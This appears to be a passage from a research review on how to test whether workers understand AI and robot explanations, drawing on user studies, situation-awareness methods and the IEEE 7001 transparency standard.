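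Everyone in the experiment saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. Colin and colleagues tested this on three tasks. Compared with people who saw no heatmaps, people whose heatmaps simply marked the eye-catching parts of each image performed about 5% worse on two tasks and 2% better on the third. These differences are too small to show that irrelevant heatmaps do much harm.

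### Predicting without being able to say why

Participants in Baer and colleagues' study didn't always know what they had learned. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern.

Conversely, nine of the 17 people in the 85% group who named the right feature did not reach 80% accuracy. The researchers could count a brief mention of "peaks" as correct, so some of these nine may not have fully understood the feature. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap. They may have had trouble with the format itself, which a more faithful heatmap would not fix.

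*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) reports a similar mismatch with an AI agent that chose moves. People who saw an explanation listing the agent's top five moves were better at describing how it worked but worse at predicting its next move, perhaps because they followed the list too closely. For a builder working near a robot, prediction is probably more urgent, since the builder has to know whether the arm is about to move. Being able to describe how the robot works matters more when something unfamiliar happens, because habits learned from ordinary cases may no longer work.

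### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy did. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of Baer and colleagues' participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone in either group could predict the AI.

The ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then the correlations were modest, between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Even among people with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings were a poor guide to the accuracy of those who scored below 80%. These subgroups were small and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, but the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use a questionnaire to find confused workers.

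#### Explanations with nothing in them

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people notice that an explanation is empty. Their 189 participants, also from Prolific, chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. While practising, one group got no explanations. A second group got empty ones, such as that starting at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The third group's explanations included the reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should wait because the monthly payments would be larger.

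When tested without help, people who had seen reasons missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had seen none. Reasons were clearly better than empty explanations, but their advantage over no explanations was less clear. People who had seen reasons earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than those who had seen no explanations, but their average error was not significantly smaller.

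The two groups with explanations were nevertheless about equally satisfied with the AI agent, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to test performance. Participants who were more satisfied with the practice session tended to make smaller errors on the test (a correlation of 0.39), but they rated the session after seeing their test results, so they already knew how well it had prepared them.

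The AI's answers were always correct, so the experiment can't distinguish understanding the AI from understanding pensions. It does show that a satisfaction survey can fail to detect the difference between a useful explanation and a restatement of the answer.

#### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

A language model's explanation can make people much more confident in predicting its answers but only slightly more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

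The gain depended on how the researchers had changed the question. Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, when they added background facts. When they reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy was only 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, but a two-point gain among 28 people, with a slight fall on one set of follow-up questions, is weak evidence of any benefit.

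The volunteers' notes suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. Someone who read that a national programme provides free or cheap school lunches could use that to answer a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations also misled volunteers with a plausible detail. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

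Such explanations seem to help language models more than they help people. They removed at least 11% of the predicting models' errors in Mayne and colleagues' test, and about 5% of the volunteers' errors in Hong and Roth's. Part of this gap may come from differences in the questions and models the two studies used. But Hong and Roth also gave their volunteers' prediction task to a language model, and its yes-or-no answers matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, which is another reason not to use models as stand-ins for people.

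When people feel they understand more, they also seem to trust the AI more. When Truss and colleagues added written explanations to heatmaps and similar displays, people whose self-rated understanding rose by one point tended to rate their trust in the AI about 0.7 points higher. That extra trust may be misplaced if people understand less than they think.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

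In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues found that people most often drew unsupported conclusions from the explanations they understood best. Their 200 online participants were good at reading charts of feature importance and maps showing which combinations of values led to which prediction, but were also especially likely to infer things these didn't show. People who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't contain the answer.

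The interviews for *Explanation Navigator* show how such mistakes arise. Xuan and colleagues asked nine participants the same four questions about each of three explanations, knowing that no single explanation could answer all four. One explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would raise the applicant's score to a target. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in this set had mattered most to the original score, but a feature can matter a great deal without being part of the smallest change. Participants made assumptions about how the explanations worked and reasoned from them, and rarely said that information was missing.

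Giving people more explanations didn't reliably help, partly because they used them to confirm what they already believed. One participant judged a feature's importance from a curve and, when a feature-importance chart gave the same ranking, took this as proof that the curve could be read that way. Another couldn't make sense of the chart and kept using the curve for everything.

This is a problem for an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) suggested pairing explanations so that each makes up for what the other lacks. For a predicted heart attack, one explanation might show that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, and the other that small changes in blood pressure and exercise would lower the predicted risk. The interviews suggest that people also need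 to be told what each explanation cannot show.

#### What corrected the mistakes

Xuan and colleagues tested this with 316 people from Prolific. Each person saw either a feature-attribution chart or a curve showing how the score would change with one feature. Some had only the explanation and a brief note on what it meant. Others could question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't be used to answer their question and why. A third group's chatbot also showed them an explanation they could use instead. If someone tried to read a feature's importance from the curve, this chatbot would say that the curve only shows the effect of changing that feature, and then show the feature-attribution chart.

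Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of them, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of these six questions answered correctly | Feature-attribution chart | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also showed a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

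The full chatbot raised accuracy by 37 percentage points for the chart and 44 for the curve. Accuracy also rose on the questions that the explanation could answer, from 68% to 80% for the chart and by 13 points for the curve, so participants hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

Part of the improvement may have come from practice. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten minutes for those without one. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because both groups spent about the same time, and it suggests that people learn the limits of an explanation better when they also see where the answer can be found. The evidence that showing another explanation isn't enough without mentioning the limits of the first comes only from the nine interviews, because the experiment had no group with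 a chatbot that did this. Even with the full chatbot, people failed to recognise more than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer.

The way a chatbot handles questions can affect how well users do their tasks, even if the explanations behind it stay the same. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace the part of an existing chatbot that interprets questions and words the replies. In a study with 30 people, users completed their tasks more accurately and in fewer turns with the new layer. But in a separate check of 71 questions, between 6% and 9% of the new layer's replies contained something that the underlying explanation didn't support.

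### Whether a test score predicts better decisions

An employer may care more about whether an inspector catches the AI's mistakes than whether the inspector can predict what it will do. A comprehension test is valid for this purpose if people who score well on it make better decisions, or if explanations that score well on it lead to better decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found reasons to doubt that good test results carry over to better decisions.

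In two experiments, participants from Mechanical Turk looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals whose fat content the AI knew, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the other, 102 people judged the meals' fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and both types of explanation.

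| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging meals | 37% | 63% |
| Right judgment when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right judgment when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but people judging the meals overruled the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar meals than when they saw ingredient lists. They still preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. The gap in overruled mistakes was 15 percentage points, or about half a meal per person, because the AI made only about three mistakes with each type of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is a less likely cause.

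They think the difference comes from attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can accept a recommendation without doing so. A third study offers some support. Its 11 participants, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while judging meals, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. If attention does explain the difference, a builder who answers every question correctly in a training room might still not listen to the robot's reasons on a busy site.

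This is stronger evidence against preference ratings than against prediction tests, because the ratings favored the wrong explanation while the prediction test only failed to detect a difference. Two types of explanation are also too few to establish how closely prediction scores and decisions are usually related.

#### Is prediction a minimum requirement?

Baer and colleagues argue that an explanation must, at a minimum, help people predict what an AI will do. If it can't do that in a simple, controlled task, it is unlikely to improve people's decisions in practice. They accept that a good prediction score doesn't guarantee good decisions.

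The argument is convincing when the worker has to anticipate the system, as someone about to step into a robot's path does, but less so when the explanation lets the worker check the answer directly. An inspector who sees a heatmap over an empty socket can reject the board without being able to predict the next board's score. A prediction test could therefore lead an employer to discard an explanation that helps with the job.

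Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 online participants estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw a single set of changes to the house that would have altered the AI's estimate. A second saw ranges of changes, such as a span of floor areas. A third saw feature-importance scores, and a fourth had no explanation. People who saw ranges estimated prices more accurately than those who had no explanation. But when they later had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses without help, they did no better than the other groups.

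Röber and colleagues take the better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model. But the estimates may have improved because people moved closer to the AI's estimate, which was on the screen. When participants later chose whether to rely on the AI or themselves, those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. People generally made larger errors on their own, so deferring to the AI would have improved their estimates whether or not they understood it. The prediction task also required participants to remember what they had learned, whereas the heatmap stayed on the screen in Baer and colleagues' test. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the minimum-requirement argument, but it shows that decisions can improve without a measurable gain in prediction.

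The wider literature is inconclusive. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and performance with the AI. A more direct test would be to give the same people a comprehension test and a set of real decisions, then check whether those who scored higher also caught more of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues couldn't do this because different people took part in their two online experiments. Röber and colleagues had the same people do both, but their main results compare groups rather than individuals.

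#### Online participants and workers

None of these experiments tested comprehension among people who use the system in their jobs. The experiment with inspectors at Siemens measured their decisions, not whether they understood the heatmaps. The closest case is Verheyden and colleagues' test of a dashboard for checking hiring software, which included people who said they worked in recruitment.

Workers might do better than online participants. An inspector who knows what a bad solder joint looks like may be able to work out what a heatmap is marking, the step at which people shown two similar foxes failed. Months of using the same system also provide far more practice than 20 training trials. But expertise can also mislead inspectors if they assume that the AI looks for the same faults as a person would. Technical training doesn't guarantee understanding either. Xuan and colleagues cite research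 in which data scientists widely misused tools for interpreting models, and other research in which their expectations of feature attributions didn't match how the methods worked.

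## Testing understanding while people work with robots

An inspector can compare a heatmap with a circuit board without either changing, but a builder beside a moving robot has less time. Someone who reads four words a second needs five seconds for a 20-word explanation, and a robot moving at one metre per second covers five metres in that time. The explanation may be out of date by then, for example if a forklift has left and a different safety limit applies. The builder may also be unable to hear a spoken answer over a saw, or to tap a screen while holding one end of a beam.

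Misreading the robot can also do more harm. It could hit a builder who wrongly expects it to stay still, and a builder can hold up the work by stepping into its path without realising that this will make it stop. Asking questions on site would also take the builder's attention off the machine. Researchers have mostly tested people with simulations and recordings instead, though a few have used real robots.

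### Freezing the action to ask questions

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. In 1988, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed measuring it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A person does a task in a simulator, which freezes at random moments and blanks its displays. The person then answers questions about the situation from memory, and researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record of that moment.

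Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, adapted this approach to explanations by asking only about the AI system's behaviour. To choose the questions, researchers list the worker's goals, the decisions that each goal involves, and the information that each decision requires. A supervisor would therefore get different questions from a builder. For the builder waiting beside the robot with the steel beam, they might include these:

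| Level | What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the system is sensing or doing | Which zone can the robot no longer see? |
| Comprehension | Why it is doing that | Which safety limit made it pause? |
| Projection | What it will do next, or if something changes | The forklift leaves, but someone is now too close to the arm. Will the robot move? |

If the robot saves a decision trace, researchers can look up the correct answers to the first two questions and work out the third from the safety rules. But the trace records only what the robot sensed. A builder may see that the zone is empty when the robot has not detected this, so each question has to make clear whether it is about the site or about what the robot sensed.

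Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used SAGAT to test explanations from a software robot that gathered materials in the video game Minecraft while a human player built a house. The 48 participants, whose average age was 22, took part online and watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. Participants always saw both players' screens. One condition added nothing, another added a short phrase stating the robot's current decision, and the third added a decision tree, a branching diagram of what the robot checked and the actions these checks led to. The game stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions.

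Neither explanation measurably affected perception. Both improved comprehension, but only the decision tree helped people predict the robot's behavior, probably because the phrase gave the current decision without showing what would change it. The stops were regularly timed, so scores in all three conditions may have been inflated by participants preparing for the next one.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, used recordings from real roads. Their car's planning software scores 146 possible paths and takes the best one. The researchers added a step that gives each path labels, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", each with a probability. The software scores the paths from these labels alone, so the dashboard shows probabilities that the planner actually used in its decision, even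 when a label is wrong about the road.

For the SAGAT test, 100 people watched online replays of drives on public roads in Las Vegas. A person had driven the car while the planner ran in the background. One group saw the labels, and a control group saw information about the car's motion instead. When the planner did something surprising, such as stopping unnecessarily, people who saw the labels scored higher on all three levels, by 1.29 standard deviations for perception, 1.00 for comprehension and 0.61 for projection. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.61 means that about 73% of people with the labels scored above the control group's average. The 95% confidence interval for projection ran from 0.20 to 1.01, so the benefit could be small or large. The labels made no reliable difference when the planner behaved as expected.

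The two experiments had different results for perception, probably because their questions differed. Paleja and colleagues asked what the robot and the player were doing, which anyone could see on the screens. Kenny and colleagues asked what information the car was using, which people can't tell from watching the road. Similarly, a builder can see that the robot has stopped but needs the explanation to learn that it has lost sight of a zone.

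Participants in both experiments only watched. They could give the explanation their full attention, as someone guiding a beam can't.

### Predicting where a robot will go

For someone working near a robot, the most useful form of forward simulation is often predicting the robot's path or whether it will stop. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people to do this for two simulated robots. A robot's policy is the set of rules for what it does in each situation. One robot delivered a package across a small grid, where every step carried a penalty and crossing mud added an extra one. Narayan disguised the mud as yellow squares, so participants had to learn the penalty from the robot's behaviour instead of relying on common sense.

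Thirty-nine volunteers from Prolific watched the robot cross several grids, then drew the path they expected it to take across a new one. If they were wrong, they saw their path beside the correct one. One group only drew paths, and another also explained its reasoning. The third group saw an erroneous example, a path the robot would not take, and had to explain and correct the mistake. Narayan had chosen these wrong paths from common mistakes in an earlier study.

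One score counted correct paths. The other, called regret, measured how much worse the predicted path was by the robot's own standards:

regret = total reward of the robot's best path − total reward of the predicted path

If the best path has a penalty of 6 points and the predicted path has a penalty of 8, the regret is 2. This gives partial credit to someone who has nearly learned the robot's priorities, but it could mislead on a building site. Suppose the robot's penalty is the same whether it goes left or right around a stack of bricks. A builder who expects it to go left when it goes right has a regret of zero and may be standing in its way. A site test should also record whether the builder would have been in the robot's path.

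Teaching with erroneous examples had no statistically significant effect on either score, immediately or when 30 participants returned 24 to 36 hours later. The erroneous-example and self-explanation groups both gave more correct answers on the later test, while the control group gave fewer, so Narayan suggests that the two methods help people remember a policy. Only 8 to 12 people per group returned, so this difference could easily be chance. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

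Participants who mostly reasoned about the robot's costs in their written explanations generally predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. A builder who has only memorised where the robot went yesterday may have trouble predicting its path after someone moves the bricks.

#### Predictions in a real car

Kenny and colleagues also studied safety drivers in a real self-driving car on a private track. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But the display showed a high probability of "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, which was consistent with the display.

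On another occasion, the driver thought the car had stopped because of a passenger drop-off zone, while the display attributed the stop to nearby parked cars. The driver moved the car away from the parked cars, and it set off again. This test was less decisive, because moving the car changed more than its distance from the parked cars. It was still useful, because the labels in the software version used for this event did not feed into the car's decision. The driver could not assume that the label was faithful and had to test it, much as a builder can test a robot's what-if answer by standing in the position it describes.

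The researchers later showed recordings of such events to 30 online volunteers and nine employees of Motional, which developed the car. The employees were drivers, test engineers and test specialists. Each person judged two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, first without the labels and then with them. Eight of the nine employees and 27 of the 30 volunteers improved at identifying the reason, and those who improved more also tended to predict better. However, people could count as improving just by becoming more confident in an answer that was already right. No group watched twice without labels, so some of the change may have come from seeing the recordings a second time. Still, the nine employees are the closest this research comes to testing workers on a machine from their own workplace.

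#### Putting a robot's actions in order

A simpler test is whether people can follow what a robot has done. Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, cut videos of a robot handling laundry into short clips and asked people to put them in order. Participants could score up to six points for the order and two for questions about the robot's intentions. Of 85 people who took part online, 58 passed the quality checks. They averaged 7.2 points with short captions, 5.8 with detailed ones and 6.6 with none, but the differences were not statistically significant. People without captions already scored over 80% of the marks, so explanations could not have raised scores much. Participants could also replay the clips as often as they liked, whereas a person sees an approaching robot's movements only once.

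### Judging understanding from what people do

People's behaviour can reveal a misunderstanding without anyone asking them a question. As the car approached a cyclist on the test track, the display showed a probability below 1% that it was close to one. The car stopped safely every time, but the driver noticed the reading and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. It turned out that the planner received no information about cyclists and a separate emergency system had been applying the brakes. The driver was right to be cautious, although the display hadn't explained why the car stopped.

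On a building site, researchers could count avoidable stops, which happen when someone enters a robot's space without needing to. According to Narayan, earlier research found that people who can anticipate a robot cause fewer safety stops. The count has to allow for time spent near the robot, since a builder who is too nervous to approach it will cause none. Researchers could also measure recovery time, from a stop until work safely resumes. A short recovery may just mean that someone pressed "restart", so researchers should check whether the robot soon stops again for the same reason. Recovery also may not show understanding, since people could fix the errors of Kumar and Edan's sorting robot just by following its instructions.

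#### When a good explanation slows people down

Paleja and colleagues measured completion time in a second Minecraft experiment. Its 30 participants were aged 18 to 23 and had played the game for at least 20 hours. This time they built the house themselves while the robot fetched materials. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the house alone.

Novices finished faster when they saw the short phrase than when they saw the decision tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. The tree was the only explanation that improved prediction when people just watched, but it didn't speed up either group when they built. Reading it took time, and the experts may already have known what to expect from a robot designed to be helpful. The researchers defined the two groups after seeing how the building times clustered,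 so other studies need to confirm the difference. The difference suggests that a builder could score well on a SAGAT test and still work better without the display.

#### Corrections as evidence

When people teach a robot by guiding its arm, their corrections may show whether they have understood what is wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with 12 people who had moderate experience of robots. The arm had to carry a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics, but it had learned one of these requirements poorly. In one condition the robot only asked for new demonstrations, in another it first showed how it would currently move, and in the third it named the requirement it was unsure about, such as distance from the laptop.

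The researchers scored the robot's later choices on a scale from the worst available path to the best. The score rose by 2.1% of the scale when the robot had named the problem, but fell by 1.8% when it had only asked for demonstrations and by 1.6% when it had shown its movement. Much of this difference arose because the learning software gave extra weight to the named requirement. When the weighting was the same in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

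Participants' choice of what to correct was more revealing. Those who saw the robot move often misidentified the problem, while the great majority of those who were told the problem reported working on it. A builder who keeps adjusting the robot's speed when the problem is its distance from people has misunderstood something. But a poor correction doesn't prove a misunderstanding, because the builder may know what is wrong and lack the skill to guide the arm.

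### What trust and satisfaction ratings miss

Many robot studies ask people only whether they trust the robot or like its explanations. These ratings don't always match performance. In Paleja and colleagues' building task, participants as a whole rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed the decision tree, although the tree gave novices no benefit and explanations slowed the experts.

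Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, relied on ratings to evaluate a four-legged robot guide dog. Twelve people followed it along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Every two or three seconds, a language model described nearby obstacles in phrases of up to eight words. Two of the three versions tested also announced the route ahead.

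Trust and satisfaction scores had a correlation of 0.949, so the two questionnaires gave nearly the same information. Two versions of the robot announced the route, and both sometimes announced turns that didn't exist. One of these two received the highest ratings. One participant noticed a mismatch and became less satisfied. The two blind or visually impaired participants said that the robot's definite tone made them trust it, but a language model can sound just as definite when it is wrong. A better test would have been to pause occasionally and ask people to point in the direction they expected to go next.

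Asking people whether they have enough information has a similar weakness. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 112 people recruited from Prolific how often household robots had succeeded at tasks and how the robots had failed. Participants felt better able to assess a robot as they received each additional type of information, but this doesn't show that they could predict when it would fail.

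Ratings also cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots interpret each other's beliefs and intentions. All eight evaluated people's responses, but none checked whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning.

### Testing at a real site

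A simulator can freeze everything at once, but when a site manager stops a robot, the forklift, the crane and the traffic outside may keep moving. Paleja and colleagues call SAGAT "highly intrusive" even in a game, so they measured awareness and performance in separate experiments. A builder answering a question about the robot may fail to notice the forklift.

One option is to ask people a question whenever the robot has already stopped. This disrupts the work little, but it tests people only on stops, and a dangerous misunderstanding may be about when the robot keeps going. Another option is to record the robot at work and test people on the recordings before a shift, as Kenny and colleagues did with drives in Las Vegas. Recordings preserve the real layout and the robot's real mistakes, but remove the noise, the physical work and the need to look in several directions.

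Other industries test people away from live work. Airlines regularly check pilots in flight simulators, where an examiner can stage an engine failure without endangering anyone, and forklift training commonly includes a practical test. A robot course could end with a similar test, in which the robot carries a foam beam around a closed yard while the trainee predicts its next move. This would require staff as well as space. On Kenny and colleagues' track, each test involved a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher in one car. None of the experiments described here compared a person's test results with the same person's later behaviour on a working site, so they can't show how well passing a yard test would carry over to site work.

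#### Who is taking the test, and how often

People can improve at a test without understanding the robot any better. In Narayan's study, two groups gave more correct answers a day later with no further teaching, perhaps because the first test gave them practice. Such practice is useful if workers learn the rule, but not if they only memorise the answers, so repeat tests need new situations.

A written test partly measures how well someone reads the language. The 30 online volunteers who watched Kenny and colleagues' track recordings were all native English speakers, whereas a building crew may not share a first language. Drawing or pointing to the robot's path requires fewer words. People also differ in how they want distances described. One visually impaired user of the guide dog found exact distances hard to picture and preferred words such as "near", while some sighted participants wanted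 numbers. The Minecraft experts showed that experience also affects the results. An average for the whole crew could therefore hide the fact that an explanation helps new workers but distracts experienced ones.

#### When the software changes

A test result applies only to the version of the robot that the worker learned. Suppose an update lowers the building-site robot's minimum visibility from 0.60 to 0.50. At a reading of 0.55, the robot used to slow down or stop, but now it carries on. If the update changes the correct answers to two questions on a 20-question test, a builder who knew all the old answers still scores 18 and passes comfortably, despite being wrong about both situations that changed. The employer should run the test situations through both versions of the software and retest everyone on any that give different results.

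A system's explanations can change as well as its behaviour. One version of Kenny and colleagues' software had a label for being close to another vehicle, but a version trained on different data did not. A driver who had learned to watch for that label would need to know that its absence no longer meant the car had room.

#### Testing the explanation or the worker

Workers may reasonably worry that an employer will judge them by how well they do on a test of whether they understand the robot's explanations. A wrong answer could mean that the worker wasn't paying attention or that the robot gave a reason nobody could have understood. If most of the crew miss the same question, the explanation or the training is more likely to be the cause, and an employer can find this out from anonymous results.

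An employer can't use anonymous results to decide whether a particular builder may work beside the robot. An employer who needs to make that decision and also check whether the explanations are clear should run two separate tests and tell workers beforehand which one they are taking, who will see the results, and what happens if they fail. Otherwise workers have a reason to hide their confusion, and the employer may not learn that an explanation is unclear until someone misreads the robot on site.

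## What technical standards require

An employer who buys a robot will usually rely on the manufacturer's claim that it meets a technical standard, and will rarely test its explanations on a large group of workers. A technical standard is a set of requirements or recommendations published by an expert body. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. IEEE 7001, which covers autonomous systems of every kind, and the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both deal directly with explanations for the people who use a machine. The main standard for industrial robots protects people mostly by means other than explanations.

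### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001-2021 in March 2022. According to IEEE, the standard applies to physical machines such as care robots and to software such as chatbots and diagnostic systems, and sets requirements but does not advise designers how to meet them. IEEE offers the text through a free-access programme (IEEE, 2021), so a safety representative can compare a supplier's claims with it.

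*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard and the reasoning behind it. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". Explainability is the part of transparency that concerns how far non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making. The definition of transparency therefore covers both faithfulness ("honest") and comprehension ("meaningful").

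The standard scores a system separately for five groups of people:

- *Users* need to know what the system is doing and why.
- *The general public and bystanders* need to know that they are dealing with a machine and, at higher levels, what data it collects about them.
- *Safety certifiers* need documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system, and at higher levels may need its source code.
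- *Accident investigators* need recordings and logs.
- *Lawyers and expert witnesses* need evidence about the manufacturer's own procedures, such as an ethical risk assessment.

Each group has a scale from 0 to 5. Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the users' scale for robots that leaves level 5 undefined. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote fuller wording from the August 2021 draft, including a level 5. They report that the published standard has no significant changes relevant to their work. The last column of the table applies the levels to Xu and colleagues' building-site robot.

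| Level for users | Requirement in the fuller wording | Version for robots | Building-site robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Barely any transparency, or none | None | Does better than this |
| 1 | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Would need a manual, which could start from its table of safety rules |
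| 2 | Interactive training material | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Would need a training version of its simulated scenario |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A "why did you just do that?" function | Meets it by naming the safety limit that was active |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation | A "what would you do if … ?" function | Meets it by applying its rules to the changed situation |
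| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Not defined | Falls short, because it answers only when someone asks |

In Winfield and colleagues' version, the levels for users are not cumulative. A designer can provide an interactive guide instead of a manual, and the building-site robot could claim levels 3 and 4 without a guide or a manual. Those two levels were beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021, but they are much easier to reach now because a language model can give almost any robot a "why" function, even if the model has no access to the robot's real reasons.

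The builder's score also depends on which group the builder belongs to. Schor and colleagues quote a definition of users that includes people who interact with the system only briefly, so a builder who asks the robot a question is a user. A bricklayer who works nearby but never speaks to it looks more like a bystander. The lowest level for bystanders requires only that the robot make clear it is a machine, although a bricklayer who misjudges the robot's next move could be injured just as badly as a user.

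Accident investigators have a stricter scale, because its levels are cumulative. Level 1 requires a device that records the situation around the robot for playback. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Level 3 requires the log to follow an existing open or industry standard and include high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. The building-site robot's decision trace includes the reasons required at level 4, but on its own it would not reach level 1 because it contains no recording of the scene.

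The standard doesn't specify which level a particular robot needs. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing it through an ethical risk assessment, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels. Their example, an imaginary cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes, needs levels 1 and 2 for users but not a "why" function, because it has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. A nurse who finds it stopped in a doorway would have to work out the cause from a warning light.

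A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A robot could therefore comply through its accident recorder alone, even if it gives no information to the people working beside it. Winfield and colleagues accept that calling a system "compliant" would be misleading by itself, and want manufacturers to report the level for every group and the evidence for each. Employers should ask for this full report.

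### Checking a feature and checking a user

Each level describes a property of the system, and the assessor determines whether that property "is demonstrably present or it is not", as Winfield and colleagues put it. For level 3, the assessor makes the robot do something, activates the "why" function and checks whether an explanation appears. The test, as they describe it, doesn't require anyone to check whether a user understood the explanation.

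Tests of a machine have the advantage of being more repeatable than tests of people. Two assessors who press the same button should reach the same verdict, whereas the result of a test on people depends partly on who takes it. For example, a standard might require 16 out of 20 builders to say correctly why a robot had stopped. If 80% of all builders could do so, a laboratory that tested 20 of them at random would pass the robot about 63% of the time, and two laboratories would disagree nearly half the time.

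A bigger test largely solves this problem but costs more. If at least 70 of 100 builders tested must understand the robot, one that 80% of all builders understand would pass more than 99% of the time, and one that only 60% understand would pass about 2% of the time. These figures assume that the builders tested are a random sample of those who will work with the robot, which would be hard for a manufacturer selling worldwide to arrange.

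Another practical advantage of a feature check is that a company can write the features into a specification before it builds anything. It can't test builders' understanding of a robot that doesn't exist yet, although it can try out mock explanations on them.

A check that only confirms an explanation is present can give good and bad explanations the same score. A check for a heatmap would pass both the accurate and the misplaced heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment, and a check for a written explanation would pass the empty ones in Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment.

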